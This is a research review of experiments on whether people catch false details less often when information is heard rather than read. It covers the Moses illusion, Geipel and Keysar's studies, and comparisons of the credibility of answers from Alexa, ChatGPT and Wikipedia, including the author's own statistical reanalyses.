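Readers miss many of these errors, so a listener's failure to catch one doesn't show that speech caused the failure. How often readers miss them depends heavily on the sentence and the task. The table gives the share of distorted sentences that fooled readers in five of the experiments Büttner lists. The figures for the two tasks come from separate experiments.

| What the researchers varied | Easier version | Fooled | Harder version | Fooled |
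|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging a statement true or false | 27% | Answering a question | 52% |
| Emphasis | On the wrong name | 9% | On another word | 34% |
| Wrong word's similarity in meaning to the right one | Low | 16% | High | 29% |
| Instructions | Put accuracy first | 18% | Balance accuracy and speed | 33% |

An assistant's errors usually come in statements, so readers might catch more of them than the results for questions suggest. But the people who saw statements had to judge whether each one was true, which few users do with every sentence of an answer. The statement also put Moses at the beginning, where he was easier to notice, so the change of task may explain only part of the improvement.

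The experiment that varied emphasis used phrasing such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". A speaker can also emphasise a word by stressing it, so an assistant's intonation might affect which errors people notice, although this experiment used printed sentences.

The rest of the sentence can also make an error harder to notice. In a 1993 experiment, researchers used a questionnaire to ask people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People associate plane crashes with many deaths, so a question about burial seems natural. Language models are good at producing text that fits its topic, so their false details may often be harder to notice.

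Familiarity seems to make mistakes harder to notice in language as well as in facts. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) asked 211 Danish high school students to underline any errors they noticed while reading for comprehension. The students were generally less likely to notice the kinds of errors that people their age often make. These errors also tended to sound like the correct form, so familiarity may not be the only reason.

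Paying readers for right answers makes them more cautious but not noticeably better at finding errors. In two further experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach tested 613 students, who either had no incentive or gained 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12. Out of 20 distorted questions, students fell for 8.9 on average with no incentive and 7.8 at the higher rate, but the number they correctly rejected hardly changed (8.8 and 9.1). The students paid at the higher rate mainly chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty.

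Telling people to put accuracy first appears to have helped more, perhaps because they took longer. They still missed almost one distorted question in five when they only had to judge whether the wording was accurate.

A few older experiments used speech, but most didn't compare it directly with writing. In 1987, Linda Baker and Judith Wagner played people sentences and asked whether each was true. Listeners caught 89% of false details in main clauses and 81% in subordinate clauses (as in "The Ark, which Moses built, carried two of every animal"). Readers who underlined false information in short paragraphs caught 80% and 69% in similar sentences. The listeners had only one sentence to judge at a time, so their higher scores don't show that people notice errors better when listening. Errors do seem harder to notice in a subordinate clause, whether people hear them or read them.

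### The same trivia questions, read and heard

In 2022, Geipel and Keysar published five experiments in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* that compared the same sentences in spoken and written form. Their count of 1,243 participants excludes 123 people in an additional group in the fourth experiment.

The first experiment most closely resembles catching a false detail in an assistant's answer. Geipel and Keysar gave 89 native English speakers in the United States 30 trivia questions online, 15 in writing and 15 as recordings of a man speaking in a neutral tone. Five questions in each set contained a wrong word. Some participants read each question and others heard it, so neither format had easier questions.

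The instructions warned that some questions might be wrong and gave an example. Participants either read each question at their own pace or heard it once, then answered on a separate page where they could not see or replay it. They could type an answer, click "Do not know" or click "Wrong".

Participants caught 53% of the distorted questions in writing and 43% in speech, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004). Most of the extra misses in speech were typical semantic illusions, in which people answer as if nothing were wrong. These rose from 37% of distorted questions in writing to 49% in speech, while "Do not know" responses stayed about the same. Participants answered 81% of the ordinary questions correctly in writing and 80% in speech.

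People also clicked "Wrong" for some ordinary questions, 3% of the time in writing and 4% in speech. Putting these false alarms and the share of errors caught into the formulas for sensitivity and response bias gives:

- Reading: d' = z(0.53) − z(0.03) = 0.08 + 1.88 = 1.96
- Listening: d' = z(0.43) − z(0.04) = −0.18 + 1.75 = 1.57

| Modality | Errors caught | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') | Response bias (c) |
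|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 53% | 3% | 1.96 | 0.90 |
| Listening | 43% | 4% | 1.57 | 0.96 |

Sensitivity is about a fifth lower for listening than for reading, while response bias hardly changes. Listening therefore seems mainly to make people worse at telling distorted questions from ordinary ones. People were reluctant to click "Wrong" whether they listened or read, even after a warning.

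These figures are only illustrative, because sensitivity calculated from group averages isn't the same as the average of each person's sensitivity, and because false alarms were rare. If listening had made people more reluctant to report errors without reducing their skill at noticing them, their false alarms should have fallen to about 1.7%. They rose to 4%, but the 95% range for that figure was 1% to 6%, so greater reluctance could still be the whole explanation.

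### Why the order of the questions mattered

The difference between reading and listening appeared only among people who heard the spoken questions first. Judging from Geipel and Keysar's statistics, the share of errors these people caught was over 20 percentage points higher in writing than in speech. People who read first did about equally well in both. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading puts people in an analytic frame of mind that carries over to listening.

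Practice could produce the same pattern. Suppose reading adds 10 points to a person's score and practice adds 13 to whichever set comes second. People who start with speech would then score 23 points higher in writing, while people who start with writing would score 3 points higher in speech, a gap small enough to look like no difference. These figures fit the results well. Practice could also have hidden the harm from a memory problem in people who read first. This undermines one of Geipel and Keysar's arguments against a memory explanation, that such a problem should have harmed listeners in either order.

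On either explanation, listeners who had just worked through 15 written questions, five of them distorted, did about as well as readers. Someone who asks an assistant about a recipe hasn't had that practice, hasn't just been warned about a particular kind of error, and has no button marked "Wrong". They would probably catch fewer false details than these participants did, whether reading or listening, but the experiment can't show whether the gap between the two would be larger or smaller.

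The assistant's error would also come in an answer rather than a question. When people hear a trivia question, they focus on finding the answer and may take the details in the question for granted. A user listening to an answer might examine it more carefully, or might just want to act on it. The trivia experiment used neither a synthetic voice nor anything longer than a single question.

### Riddles and logic problems

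In the other four experiments, Geipel and Keysar tested reasoning rather than whether people notice wrong words. Three used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second. As in the trivia experiment, the researchers included problems without a trap.

In a Chicago laboratory, 353 people each read or heard five riddles. Readers solved 35% and listeners 25%. The two groups did almost equally well on two ordinary problems, at 88% and 87%. The reading group had a much larger share of women, which is unusual when researchers assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

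The effect also appeared in the next experiment, which used Chinese, whose writing system represents sound very differently from the English alphabet. Among 389 native Mandarin speakers from Beijing, listeners scored 26 points lower on riddles than on ordinary problems, while readers scored 15 points lower.

Another experiment tested whether people could judge an argument's logic separately from its conclusion. In one example, the premises were that all living things need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion was that roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because needing water doesn't make something a living thing. Geipel and Keysar gave 149 people 12 arguments in which the logic conflicted with what people believe. Readers judged 60% correctly and listeners 54%. This is the weakest of the five results, because the difference was just significant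 in one statistical test (p = .041) and just missed significance in another (p = .051).

Judging an argument means comparing statements, as catching a contradiction in an assistant's answer does, so the result fits Clinton-Lisell's finding on inferential questions.

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. *Language modality influences risk perception*, by Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues from the same research group, reports three more experiments, in which 984 people read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies. Whether people read or listened affected how risky and beneficial the technologies seemed to them. This supports the idea that the format can change judgement, but it doesn't confirm that listeners miss more errors.

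### How much depends on rereading

In their fourth experiment, Geipel and Keysar tested whether readers did better simply because they could reread. They divided 386 people into three groups. One read each riddle as ordinary text, one heard it, and one read it a phrase at a time, clicking to see the next phrase and unable to go back.

| How people received the riddles | Riddles solved | Ordinary problems solved |
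|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 54% | 90% |
| Text in phrases, with no going back | 47% | 88% |
| Speech | 37% | 87% |

People who read in phrases and could not go back scored 7 points lower than ordinary readers, and listeners scored 10 points lower still. On these figures, being unable to go back explains about two fifths of the 17-point difference between ordinary reading and listening. All three differences between groups were statistically significant, although the result for rereading was the weakest (p = .034).

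The remaining 10 points aren't purely an effect of hearing the words rather than seeing them, because people who read in phrases also controlled the pace. They could stop to think in the middle of a riddle and reread the phrase in front of them. Listeners heard the riddle at the speaker's pace and could pause only when it had finished. Separating modality from pace would have required another group who saw the phrases at the speed of the recording.

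The logic experiment comes closer to giving listeners and readers the same control over the pace. Both groups received the two premises and the conclusion on separate screens and clicked to continue. Readers still did better, but by only 6 points. They could also dwell on each short line, so they still had slightly more control than listeners. The tasks are too different to tell whether the gap was smaller because listeners could pause.

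Research on the Moses illusion suggests that rereading matters less in a short question. In one of the experiments in Büttner's table, Reder and Kusbit let people read the question one word at a time at their own pace. People missed the distortion 32% of the time, about the same as the 33% to 35% in similar experiments with normal presentation. A reader who can stop on the word "Moses" may not need to return to it. A listener can't stop on a word or return to it unless the assistant pauses or the user interrupts.

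### Whether listening makes people more intuitive

Geipel and Keysar argue that people think more intuitively when they listen and more analytically when they read. Children learn to speak without formal teaching and mostly hear speech in casual settings, while reading takes years of instruction and people often do it at school or work. In their account, a quick, intuitive answer therefore comes to mind more easily when people listen, and reading encourages them to check it.

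Their main evidence is that listeners did worse on trick questions but about as well on ordinary ones. They reason that if speech were simply harder to follow, listeners would have done worse on both. But many of the ordinary questions may have been too easy to show a difference. In the trivia experiment, readers answered 81% of them correctly, said they didn't know 16% of the time and clicked "Wrong" 3% of the time. Readers who thought they knew the answer were almost always right, so the ordinary questions measured knowledge more than careful processing. The ordinary problems in the two American riddle experiments were also easy, with scores of 87% to 90%.

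The Beijing experiment provides some evidence of a more general disadvantage. Geipel and Keysar give the two gaps between ordinary problems and riddles, but not the separate scores. Their statistics can still show roughly how much worse listeners did on ordinary problems. F measures the size of an effect relative to the variation between people. It was 47.47 for modality overall and 20.87 for the difference between the gaps, which was 11 points. If people who did well on one kind of problem didn't tend to do badly on the other, then:

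Listeners' loss on ordinary problems ≥ (11 / 2) × (√(47.47 / 20.87) − 1) ≈ 2.8 points

So listeners probably scored at least about three points lower on the ordinary problems. A technical fault may explain part of this gap, because some listeners couldn't hear every recording. Among people with complete data, the same calculation gives a loss of at least about 1.4 points. Listeners still lost much more on the riddles, but the loss on ordinary problems doesn't fit well with Geipel and Keysar's statement that scores on those problems were comparable in all their studies.

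A wrong answer to a riddle is also an imperfect sign of intuitive thinking. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with 201 participants, who thought aloud while solving similar riddles. Most correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong ones didn't, but there were exceptions to both. The riddles therefore measure reflection reasonably well for a group, but less reliably for any single answer.

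The link between success and slow thinking seems weaker for the Moses illusion. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had people answer quickly while doing a second task that demanded attention, then give a final answer with no time limit. Some people rejected the distorted questions without needing time to deliberate. A listener might therefore miss the wrong name because this quick recognition failed, rather than because they relied on intuition instead of analysis.

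Brain research hasn't settled the matter either. Geipel and Keysar cite scans in which spoken and written stories activated different parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in controlling thought. But Offord's *The Brain Interprets Spoken and Written Language the Same Way* describes a 2019 study in which the brain represented the meanings of words almost identically whether people heard or read them. Both could be true, since people might represent a word's meaning the same way but control their thinking about it differently. Neither result shows what happens when someone checks a claim.

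The main alternative to the intuition account is that listening leaves people with less time or working memory for checking. Geipel and Keysar reply that people usually remember short lists of digits or letters better when they hear them than when they read them. But remembering a list is much simpler than comparing a statement with stored knowledge, so this doesn't rule out the alternative. Their questionnaires don't clearly support the intuition account either. In the trivia experiment, neither people's liking for effortful thinking nor their faith in intuition helped explain the difference between listening and reading.

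Across the experiments, the evidence that listeners did worse is stronger than the evidence for why they did. An experiment with harder ordinary questions and matched timing could help decide between the explanations.

### Whether an unclear sentence makes people more careful

If people accept a sentence because it feels familiar, making it harder to process might make them more suspicious. Song and Schwarz tested this by printing the Moses question in either a plain font or a grey script that was harder to read. Of the 17 students who saw the plain font, 15 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who saw the script.

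The script also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives (Switzerland), from 88% to 53%. The students seem to have become less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a different distorted question, the script reduced wrong answers from 47% to 23%. Correct objections rose from 23% to 40%, but this could have been chance.

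Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *The effect of font readability on the Moses illusion* (Janoušková, Kocyan and colleagues, 2022) reports no significant difference among 87 students. The error was caught by 43% of those who read the difficult font and 37% of those who read the easy one. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), by a student team, does report an effect among 52 people tested online. Of those who saw the easy font, 92% fell for the illusion, compared with 69% of those who saw the difficult one (p = .04). All these samples were small, and each person saw only one distorted question.

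There is more evidence on the related claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) combines an earlier experiment that appeared to show a benefit with 16 attempts to repeat it. Overall, the fonts slowed people slightly but didn't help them find the right answers. Maths problems differ from semantic illusions, but this result makes it less likely that such fonts have a large and dependable effect on how people answer the Moses question.

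Song and Schwarz predicted that clear audio would have the same effect as clear print, so people would notice fewer errors in it than in speech with background noise. If they are right, the clear voices of current assistants could make false details easier to miss. But none of these experiments tested speech, and the mixed results for print are weak evidence for the prediction. Even if it is right, making voices less clear would be a poor remedy because it would also make words harder to understand.

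### Errors that people half notice

People can also feel uneasy about an error without objecting to it. In all three of their experiments, Beucler and colleagues found that people who fell for a distorted question were less confident in their answers than they were on ordinary questions. This was true even when they had to answer quickly while doing the second task. They apparently registered some of the mismatch, although it didn't change their answer. Researchers who count only objections would miss this.

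Listeners sometimes notice an obvious error only after a short delay. In a 2005 experiment, Mante Nieuwland and Jos Van Berkum recorded brain activity while people listened to stories in which a central character, such as a tourist, suddenly became an object, such as a suitcase. A word that makes no sense in its context usually produces a distinctive electrical response within about 400 milliseconds. In this experiment that response was missing, and a different one began after 500 to 600 milliseconds. This suggests that the listeners briefly accepted the suitcase as a character before realising that something was wrong.

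At 160 words a minute, a half-second delay lasts little more than one word, so it shouldn't prevent a listener from catching an error. A vague doubt, such as unease about the advice on Tylenol, may take longer to resolve, and by then the assistant may be on the next sentence.

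## Experiments that gave people the same wrong answers by voice and in text

Geipel and Keysar's participants heard one trivia question at a time, whereas someone using a voice assistant hears a longer answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Two studies from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, come closer to that situation. The researchers wrote answers containing deliberate errors and gave people the same words either in writing or in a synthetic voice. In all four experiments, which involved about 2,000 people, errors lowered an answer's perceived credibility less when people heard it than when they read it on an ordinary page. But participants weren't required to point out errors, and part of the difference may come from the assistant's conversational style rather than the sound of its voice.

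### A search result and a smart speaker

Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), told 399 German-speaking adults that they would receive results from a new product named Yoursearch. They described it to some people as a search engine and to others as a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant. Everyone received six answers. Readers saw each one as a single search result, and listeners heard a recording of Alexa reading the same words.

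The questions covered health risks (such as those of e-cigarettes), simple facts (such as how many bones a person has) and what to do in a particular situation. Each category had one accurate answer and one that contained false information. For example, the answer about stopping nosebleeds was correct, but the answer about meeting a wolf gave wrong advice, such as feeding it. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. The average of the three ratings was the answer's perceived credibility.

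Gaiser and Utz fitted a statistical model to the ratings. For the first experiment it gives:

Rating = 5.73 + 0.12 × voice − 0.57 × inaccurate + 0.21 × voice × inaccurate

Voice is 1 for a listener and 0 for a reader. Inaccurate is 1 for an answer with false information and 0 for an accurate one. False information therefore lowered an answer's score by 0.57 points in text and 0.36 in voice. The last term, called an interaction, measures how much smaller this drop was in voice than in text. Gaiser and Utz then published their predictions, repeated the experiment with 398 people, and found almost the same interaction, 0.19 points.

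| Experiment and modality | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First, voice | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second, text | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Second, voice | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Discernment was more than a third lower for listeners in both experiments. Combining the two gives a difference of about 0.20 points, with a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.31. (The article also prints average ratings for each group, which don't all agree with the model. They would make the difference larger, at 0.32 points in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second.)

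Voice mainly raised the ratings of inaccurate answers. Listeners rated these about three tenths of a point higher than readers did, but rated accurate answers only about a tenth of a point higher, a difference that could easily be chance. If voice made all answers equally more believable, the two differences should have been the same.

But readers also gave the inaccurate answers more than 5 points out of 7, well above the midpoint of 4. The difference between listeners and readers was small compared with how readily both groups accepted false information.

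The accurate and inaccurate answers were about different questions, so the discernment figures of 0.57 and 0.36 may partly reflect the topics as well as how people reacted to errors. For example, an answer about wolves may seem less believable than one about nosebleeds even when both are right. That would affect both readers and listeners, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

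Inaccuracy lowered ratings more among people who were less interested in the topic. Gaiser and Utz had expected the opposite, because they thought people who found a topic relevant to their lives would examine the answer more closely. One possible reason is that interested people thought they already knew the answer and skimmed it. Another is that people who knew little about a topic tried harder than they might at home because they were in a study.

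### Answers that name no source

Gaiser and Utz also varied the source each answer named. Some answers named a reputable source, such as an official authority or a public broadcaster, and others named a less reputable one, such as a lifestyle magazine or a commercial website. Some named no source, which is common with smart speakers.

In the first experiment, readers rated answers with a reputable source at 5.65, those with a poor source at 5.35 and those with no source at 5.34, so they penalised a missing source as much as a poor one. Listeners rated answers with a reputable source at 5.79, those with a poor source at 5.41 and those with no source at 5.79. They paid attention to a poor source but didn't seem to mind a missing one.

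The second experiment replicated the result for listeners, who gave an average of 5.81 to answers with a reputable source and 5.91 to answers without one. The article's results for readers contradict each other. In the text, readers' average ratings are almost equal for answers with a reputable source and answers with no source (5.60 and 5.58), and the interaction between voice and source is not significant (p = .17). In a table, readers rated unsourced answers 0.19 points lower, and the interaction for missing sources is significant (p = .006).

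Gaiser and Utz consider the interaction not replicated. It is safer to conclude that listeners believe an unsourced answer about as much as one from a reputable source. It is unclear whether readers are any more careful. The readers' reaction in the first experiment may have depended on the layout, because people are used to seeing a website's name on a search result and may notice when it is missing.

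### An encyclopedia, a typed chatbot and Alexa

A smart speaker differs from a search result because it uses sound and seems to be talking to the person. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tried to separate these two differences by adding a typed chatbot, which converses without sound.

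Their first experiment, in June 2023, had 556 participants in the UK. Some read screenshots of Wikipedia pages, some watched videos of ChatGPT typing out its answers, and some watched videos of an Alexa device speaking. The researchers had altered or written all the answers, so the words were the same in each format. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

The six questions were about wolves, hookah smoking, the number of deaths on the Titanic, appendicitis, the number of bones in the body and Slovenia. Each had an accurate answer and a version with two to four errors. Every participant received three accurate and three inaccurate answers, and for about half of them the researchers swapped which questions had the inaccurate answers. This avoids the problem in Gaiser and Utz's design, because the researchers tested both right and wrong answers to each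 question.

Some errors were false facts, but others were contradictions that anyone could in principle catch without knowing the subject. The inaccurate answer about wolves correctly recommended making loud noises, but explained that this would stop the wolf from noticing you. Catching the contradiction in the appendicitis answer required remembering slightly more. According to Utz in *Hearing or Reading*, the answer listed the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of people with appendicitis don't have the typical symptoms.

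People rated accurate answers higher than inaccurate ones overall, but the gap was smaller for Alexa than for Wikipedia (p < .001). Anderl and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2023 with 666 people and again found a smaller gap for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia (p = .008). This time, about half the participants saw versions without brand names, such as a generic voice assistant in place of Alexa. Removing the brands made no detectable difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on people's opinions of Alexa or Wikipedia.

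The interaction between format and accuracy accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained in the first experiment, and 2% in the second. Accuracy itself accounted for 22% and 6%. People in every format therefore responded to errors, but the format changed how strongly they did so. The effect is hard to express in points because the article gives the top of the rating scale as 7 in one place and 5 in another. This doesn't affect the statistical tests.

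Anderl and colleagues left two topics, wolves and bones, out of their second experiment. People had rated the wolf answers as less credible than the others overall, which supports the suspicion that Gaiser and Utz's wolf question lowered ratings for reasons other than its errors. On the bones question, people who heard Alexa or watched ChatGPT had rated the inaccurate answer slightly higher than the accurate one. The effect remained after this question was dropped, which suggests that the question hadn't caused the whole effect.

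In both experiments, each rating covered a whole answer with several errors, so the ratings don't show which errors people missed or whether listeners had more trouble with contradictions than with false facts.

### How much depends on sound

Alexa differs from Wikipedia both in speaking its answers and in its conversational style. The comparison between the voice and the typed chatbot is more relevant to people deciding whether to talk to ChatGPT or type to it, and the two experiments gave different results for that comparison.

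| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against encyclopedia | Discernment lower for voice (p < .001) | Discernment lower for voice (p = .008) |
| Voice against typed chatbot | Discernment lower for voice (p = .02) | No clear difference (p = .665) |
| Typed chatbot against encyclopedia | No clear difference (p = .212) | Discernment lower for chatbot (p = .029) |

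In the first experiment, people told right from wrong answers about as well with the typed chatbot as with the encyclopedia, but in the second they did about as poorly with it as with the spoken answers. Anderl and colleagues think that reading helps people do this and that a conversational format makes it harder. A typed chatbot's answers are both written and conversational, so its results should fall somewhere in between.

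Both experiments' results make sense if the typed chatbot falls about halfway between the encyclopedia and the voice assistant, since chance could easily make it look closer to the encyclopedia in one sample and to the voice assistant in another. But only one of the two experiments gives clear evidence that sound itself makes errors harder to judge. The evidence that errors are harder to judge from a voice assistant than from an encyclopedia page is considerably stronger.

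A chat layout can make people worse at telling true claims from false ones, even without sound. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts as images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

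| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Participants rated the false texts as more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article, but the format made no detectable difference to their ratings of the true texts. Discernment was 46% lower for the chatbot than for the article. This is a larger proportional drop than Gaiser and Utz found for voice, but the texts, scales and participants differed too much for a close comparison. Frequent chatbot users were no better or worse at rejecting the false texts in the ChatGPT format than people who rarely used chatbots.

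Factors other than the conversation layout may have contributed to the difference. The article had a photograph and share buttons, while the ChatGPT version had no pictures. The forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise, which could explain why its false claims did best. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say which format they had seen. The remaining participants had noticed the format, so it may have influenced them more than it would the average user. The study used only two true and two false texts, so a single unusual claim could have greatly affected the results.

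Even so, the study suggests that hearing may not explain the whole difference between a smart speaker and a web page. Much of it might remain if the assistant typed its answers. Anderl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational nature was less obvious.

Sound itself may still make information seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated a system's information as more accurate when they received speech with the text than when they received only text. The fact that spoken words disappear can't easily explain this, because both groups could read the words. The result is relevant to products such as ChatGPT Voice that also show text, but higher ratings alone don't show that people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

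### Testing the explanations with questionnaires

To find out why the formats differed, Anderl and colleagues also asked participants, after the last answer, to rate how easy the information was to understand, how much mental effort they had put in and how much they had enjoyed the experience. Participants also rated social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. The table gives the averages for the first and second experiments, in that order.

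| Question | Voice | Typed chatbot | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding (1–7) | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 86.9, 77.5 | 85.1, 75.2 | 85.9, 72.8 |
| Social presence (1–7) | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |

There was no reliable difference in reported effort between reading and listening, although the researchers had expected people to think harder when reading. This is only weak evidence against the idea that listeners believe more because they think less, since people can't always tell how carefully they are thinking, and nearly everyone claimed to have tried hard.

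The researchers then used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For each possible step, such as social presence, it multiplies two numbers:

Indirect effect = (effect of the format on social presence) × (link between social presence and credibility)

People felt more social presence with both the chatbot and Alexa than with the encyclopedia, and those who felt more of it found the answers more credible. But people also found the two conversational formats, taken together, harder to understand, and those who found information harder to understand believed it less. These two effects roughly cancelled out. The conversational formats kept nearly all of their advantage in credibility after the researchers allowed for both effects, so the questionnaires left most of that advantage unexplained.

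People found Alexa harder to follow and less enjoyable than the typed chatbot, and both drawbacks were associated with lower credibility. In the second experiment, after adjusting for them, the voice had a significant credibility advantage that did not appear in the unadjusted averages. If ease and enjoyment affect belief, a clearer and more pleasant voice than Alexa's in 2023 could make spoken answers more credible than they were in these experiments.

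The analysis can't establish that, because the researchers measured people's feelings but didn't control them. Believing the answers might have made people enjoy them more, rather than the reverse. Participants also gave these ratings only once, after judging all the answers. And the researchers used the analysis to explain overall credibility, not discernment, so it doesn't show why people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Anderl and colleagues suggest changing one feature at a time instead, for example by making the voice sound more mechanical or reminding readers that people wrote the encyclopedia.

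### Distrusting a product but believing its answers

Anderl and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted each kind of source in general. In both experiments, people rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, with no significant difference between voice assistants and chatbots. But when people judged the actual answers, they found them more credible from Alexa than from an encyclopedia.

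People can therefore be sceptical of voice assistants in general and still accept what one tells them. When asked how much they trust voice assistants, they probably think about a product's reputation. A specific answer can be judged on other grounds, such as how plausible it sounds, and their general doubts may not come to mind. Surveys of trust in voice assistants could easily underestimate how often people believe a wrong answer.

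This also casts some doubt on whether general warnings help. Many participants presumably knew in 2023 that chatbots could be wrong, as their low general trust suggests, but they still didn't rate the chatbot's or Alexa's answers lower than the encyclopedia's.

### Studies that found no difference between audio and text

Earlier research on news has had mixed results. Gaiser and Utz describe studies in which people found television news more credible than newspapers, and others in which they judged online news more favourably as text than as audio or video.

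Sundar, Molina and Cho's *Seeing Is Believing* (2021) compared audio and text more directly. Interviewers in and around Delhi and Patna showed 180 people one of three false stories on WhatsApp, as text, audio or video. The stories were about rice made of plastic, a salesman whom villagers accused of being a terrorist, and a politician who appeared to be drunk. On a seven-point scale, credibility averaged 3.87 for text, 3.94 for audio and 4.58 for video. People found video significantly more credible than text or audio, which didn't differ significantly from each other (p = .78).

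This result is more compatible with Gaiser and Utz's than it seems. With about 60 people in each group, the 95% range for the difference between audio and text runs from about −0.46 to 0.60. That easily includes Gaiser and Utz's result, in which listeners rated inaccurate answers 0.3 points higher than readers did. When the interviewers asked whether the story was real or fake, 48% of those who heard it thought it was real, compared with 33% of those who read it. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Gaiser and Utz's result.

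The recordings also differed from an assistant reading out an answer. In the story about the politician, the audio was supposed to be evidence. Someone had slowed down a recording of him to make him sound drunk. One listener believed the story because the politician himself was speaking, while others rejected it because the voice didn't sound like his. All three stories were false, so the experiment couldn't measure how well people tell true stories from false ones.

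In a more recent experiment, Tessitore and colleagues had participants complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or by speech, then answer nine questions. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how truthful they found ChatGPT or in how much they doubted its accuracy. Those who had spoken to it reported more trust in technological systems generally (p = .019), but with nine independent questions, there would be about a 16% chance of at least one result that strong even if speech made no difference.

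The experiment was probably too small to detect an effect like Gaiser and Utz's. If each person used only one version and the groups were equal in size, the reported statistics imply about 65 participants. Gaiser and Utz's listeners rated inaccurate answers about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than readers did, and an experiment with 65 people would detect a difference that large only about one time in six. The tasks contained no planted errors, so people could have trusted both versions equally and still been worse at noticing mistakes in one of them.

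### Recorded answers and live conversations

Tessitore and colleagues' participants talked to a real assistant, but people in the four Tübingen experiments judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. Someone who wants to know how to treat a nosebleed may listen more critically than someone who hears about it in an online survey, or less critically because they're glad to have an answer. They may also know more about the subject, which would help them catch factual errors.

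Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger when people talk to an assistant themselves, because that should feel more like dealing with an intelligent being. Gaiser and Utz note that people often do other things while using a smart speaker, which could make them less critical than participants who only listened. For both reasons, the experiments may understate the problem. But live users can also interrupt the assistant, which participants in these experiments could not do.

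A fair comparison required giving everyone the same words, but this removed differences that matter in real use, such as shorter spoken replies and misheard questions. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of changing only the format, not how many errors people would miss if they switched from typing to talking.

The voices are also out of date. Gaiser and Utz used Alexa's voice in both experiments, and Anderl and colleagues filmed an Alexa device in 2023. Alexa read out finished text and couldn't react to the listener, whereas GPT‑Live can. Some participants may also have recognised Alexa and brought expectations from using it at home. No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a current live voice model's replies and compared how well people judged those replies when they heard them and when they read them.

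### What a credibility rating leaves out

A credibility rating doesn't show whether a person noticed an error. Someone may give an answer 4 out of 7 because they noticed a contradiction, because the topic seemed doubtful or because they rarely give high marks. Measuring discernment removes much of this ambiguity, but average ratings still don't show how many people noticed something wrong.

Suppose people who notice an error lower their rating by a fixed amount, and everyone else rates the answer as if it were accurate. The rating drops of 0.57 and 0.36 points in Gaiser and Utz's first experiment would then correspond to the following shares of people who noticed the error.

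| Points taken off by people who notice | Readers who notice | Listeners who notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 18% |
| 3 | 19% | 12% |
| 4 | 14% | 9% |

Whichever row is closest to the truth, listeners would notice errors a little over a third less often than readers. But the averages would fit equally well if 19% of both groups noticed the errors and the listeners who did took off about 1.9 points instead of 3. Listeners need help noticing errors in the first case, but in the second they notice them as often as readers and don't take them seriously enough, so presenting the facts more clearly might do little for them.

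The spread of the ratings suggests that people reacted very differently to the same errors. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of readers' ratings was 1.00 for accurate answers and 1.52 for inaccurate ones. The increase was smaller for listeners, from 1.03 to 1.29. The ratings would spread out this way if some people marked the false answers down sharply while most barely reacted, although differences between the questions could also contribute.

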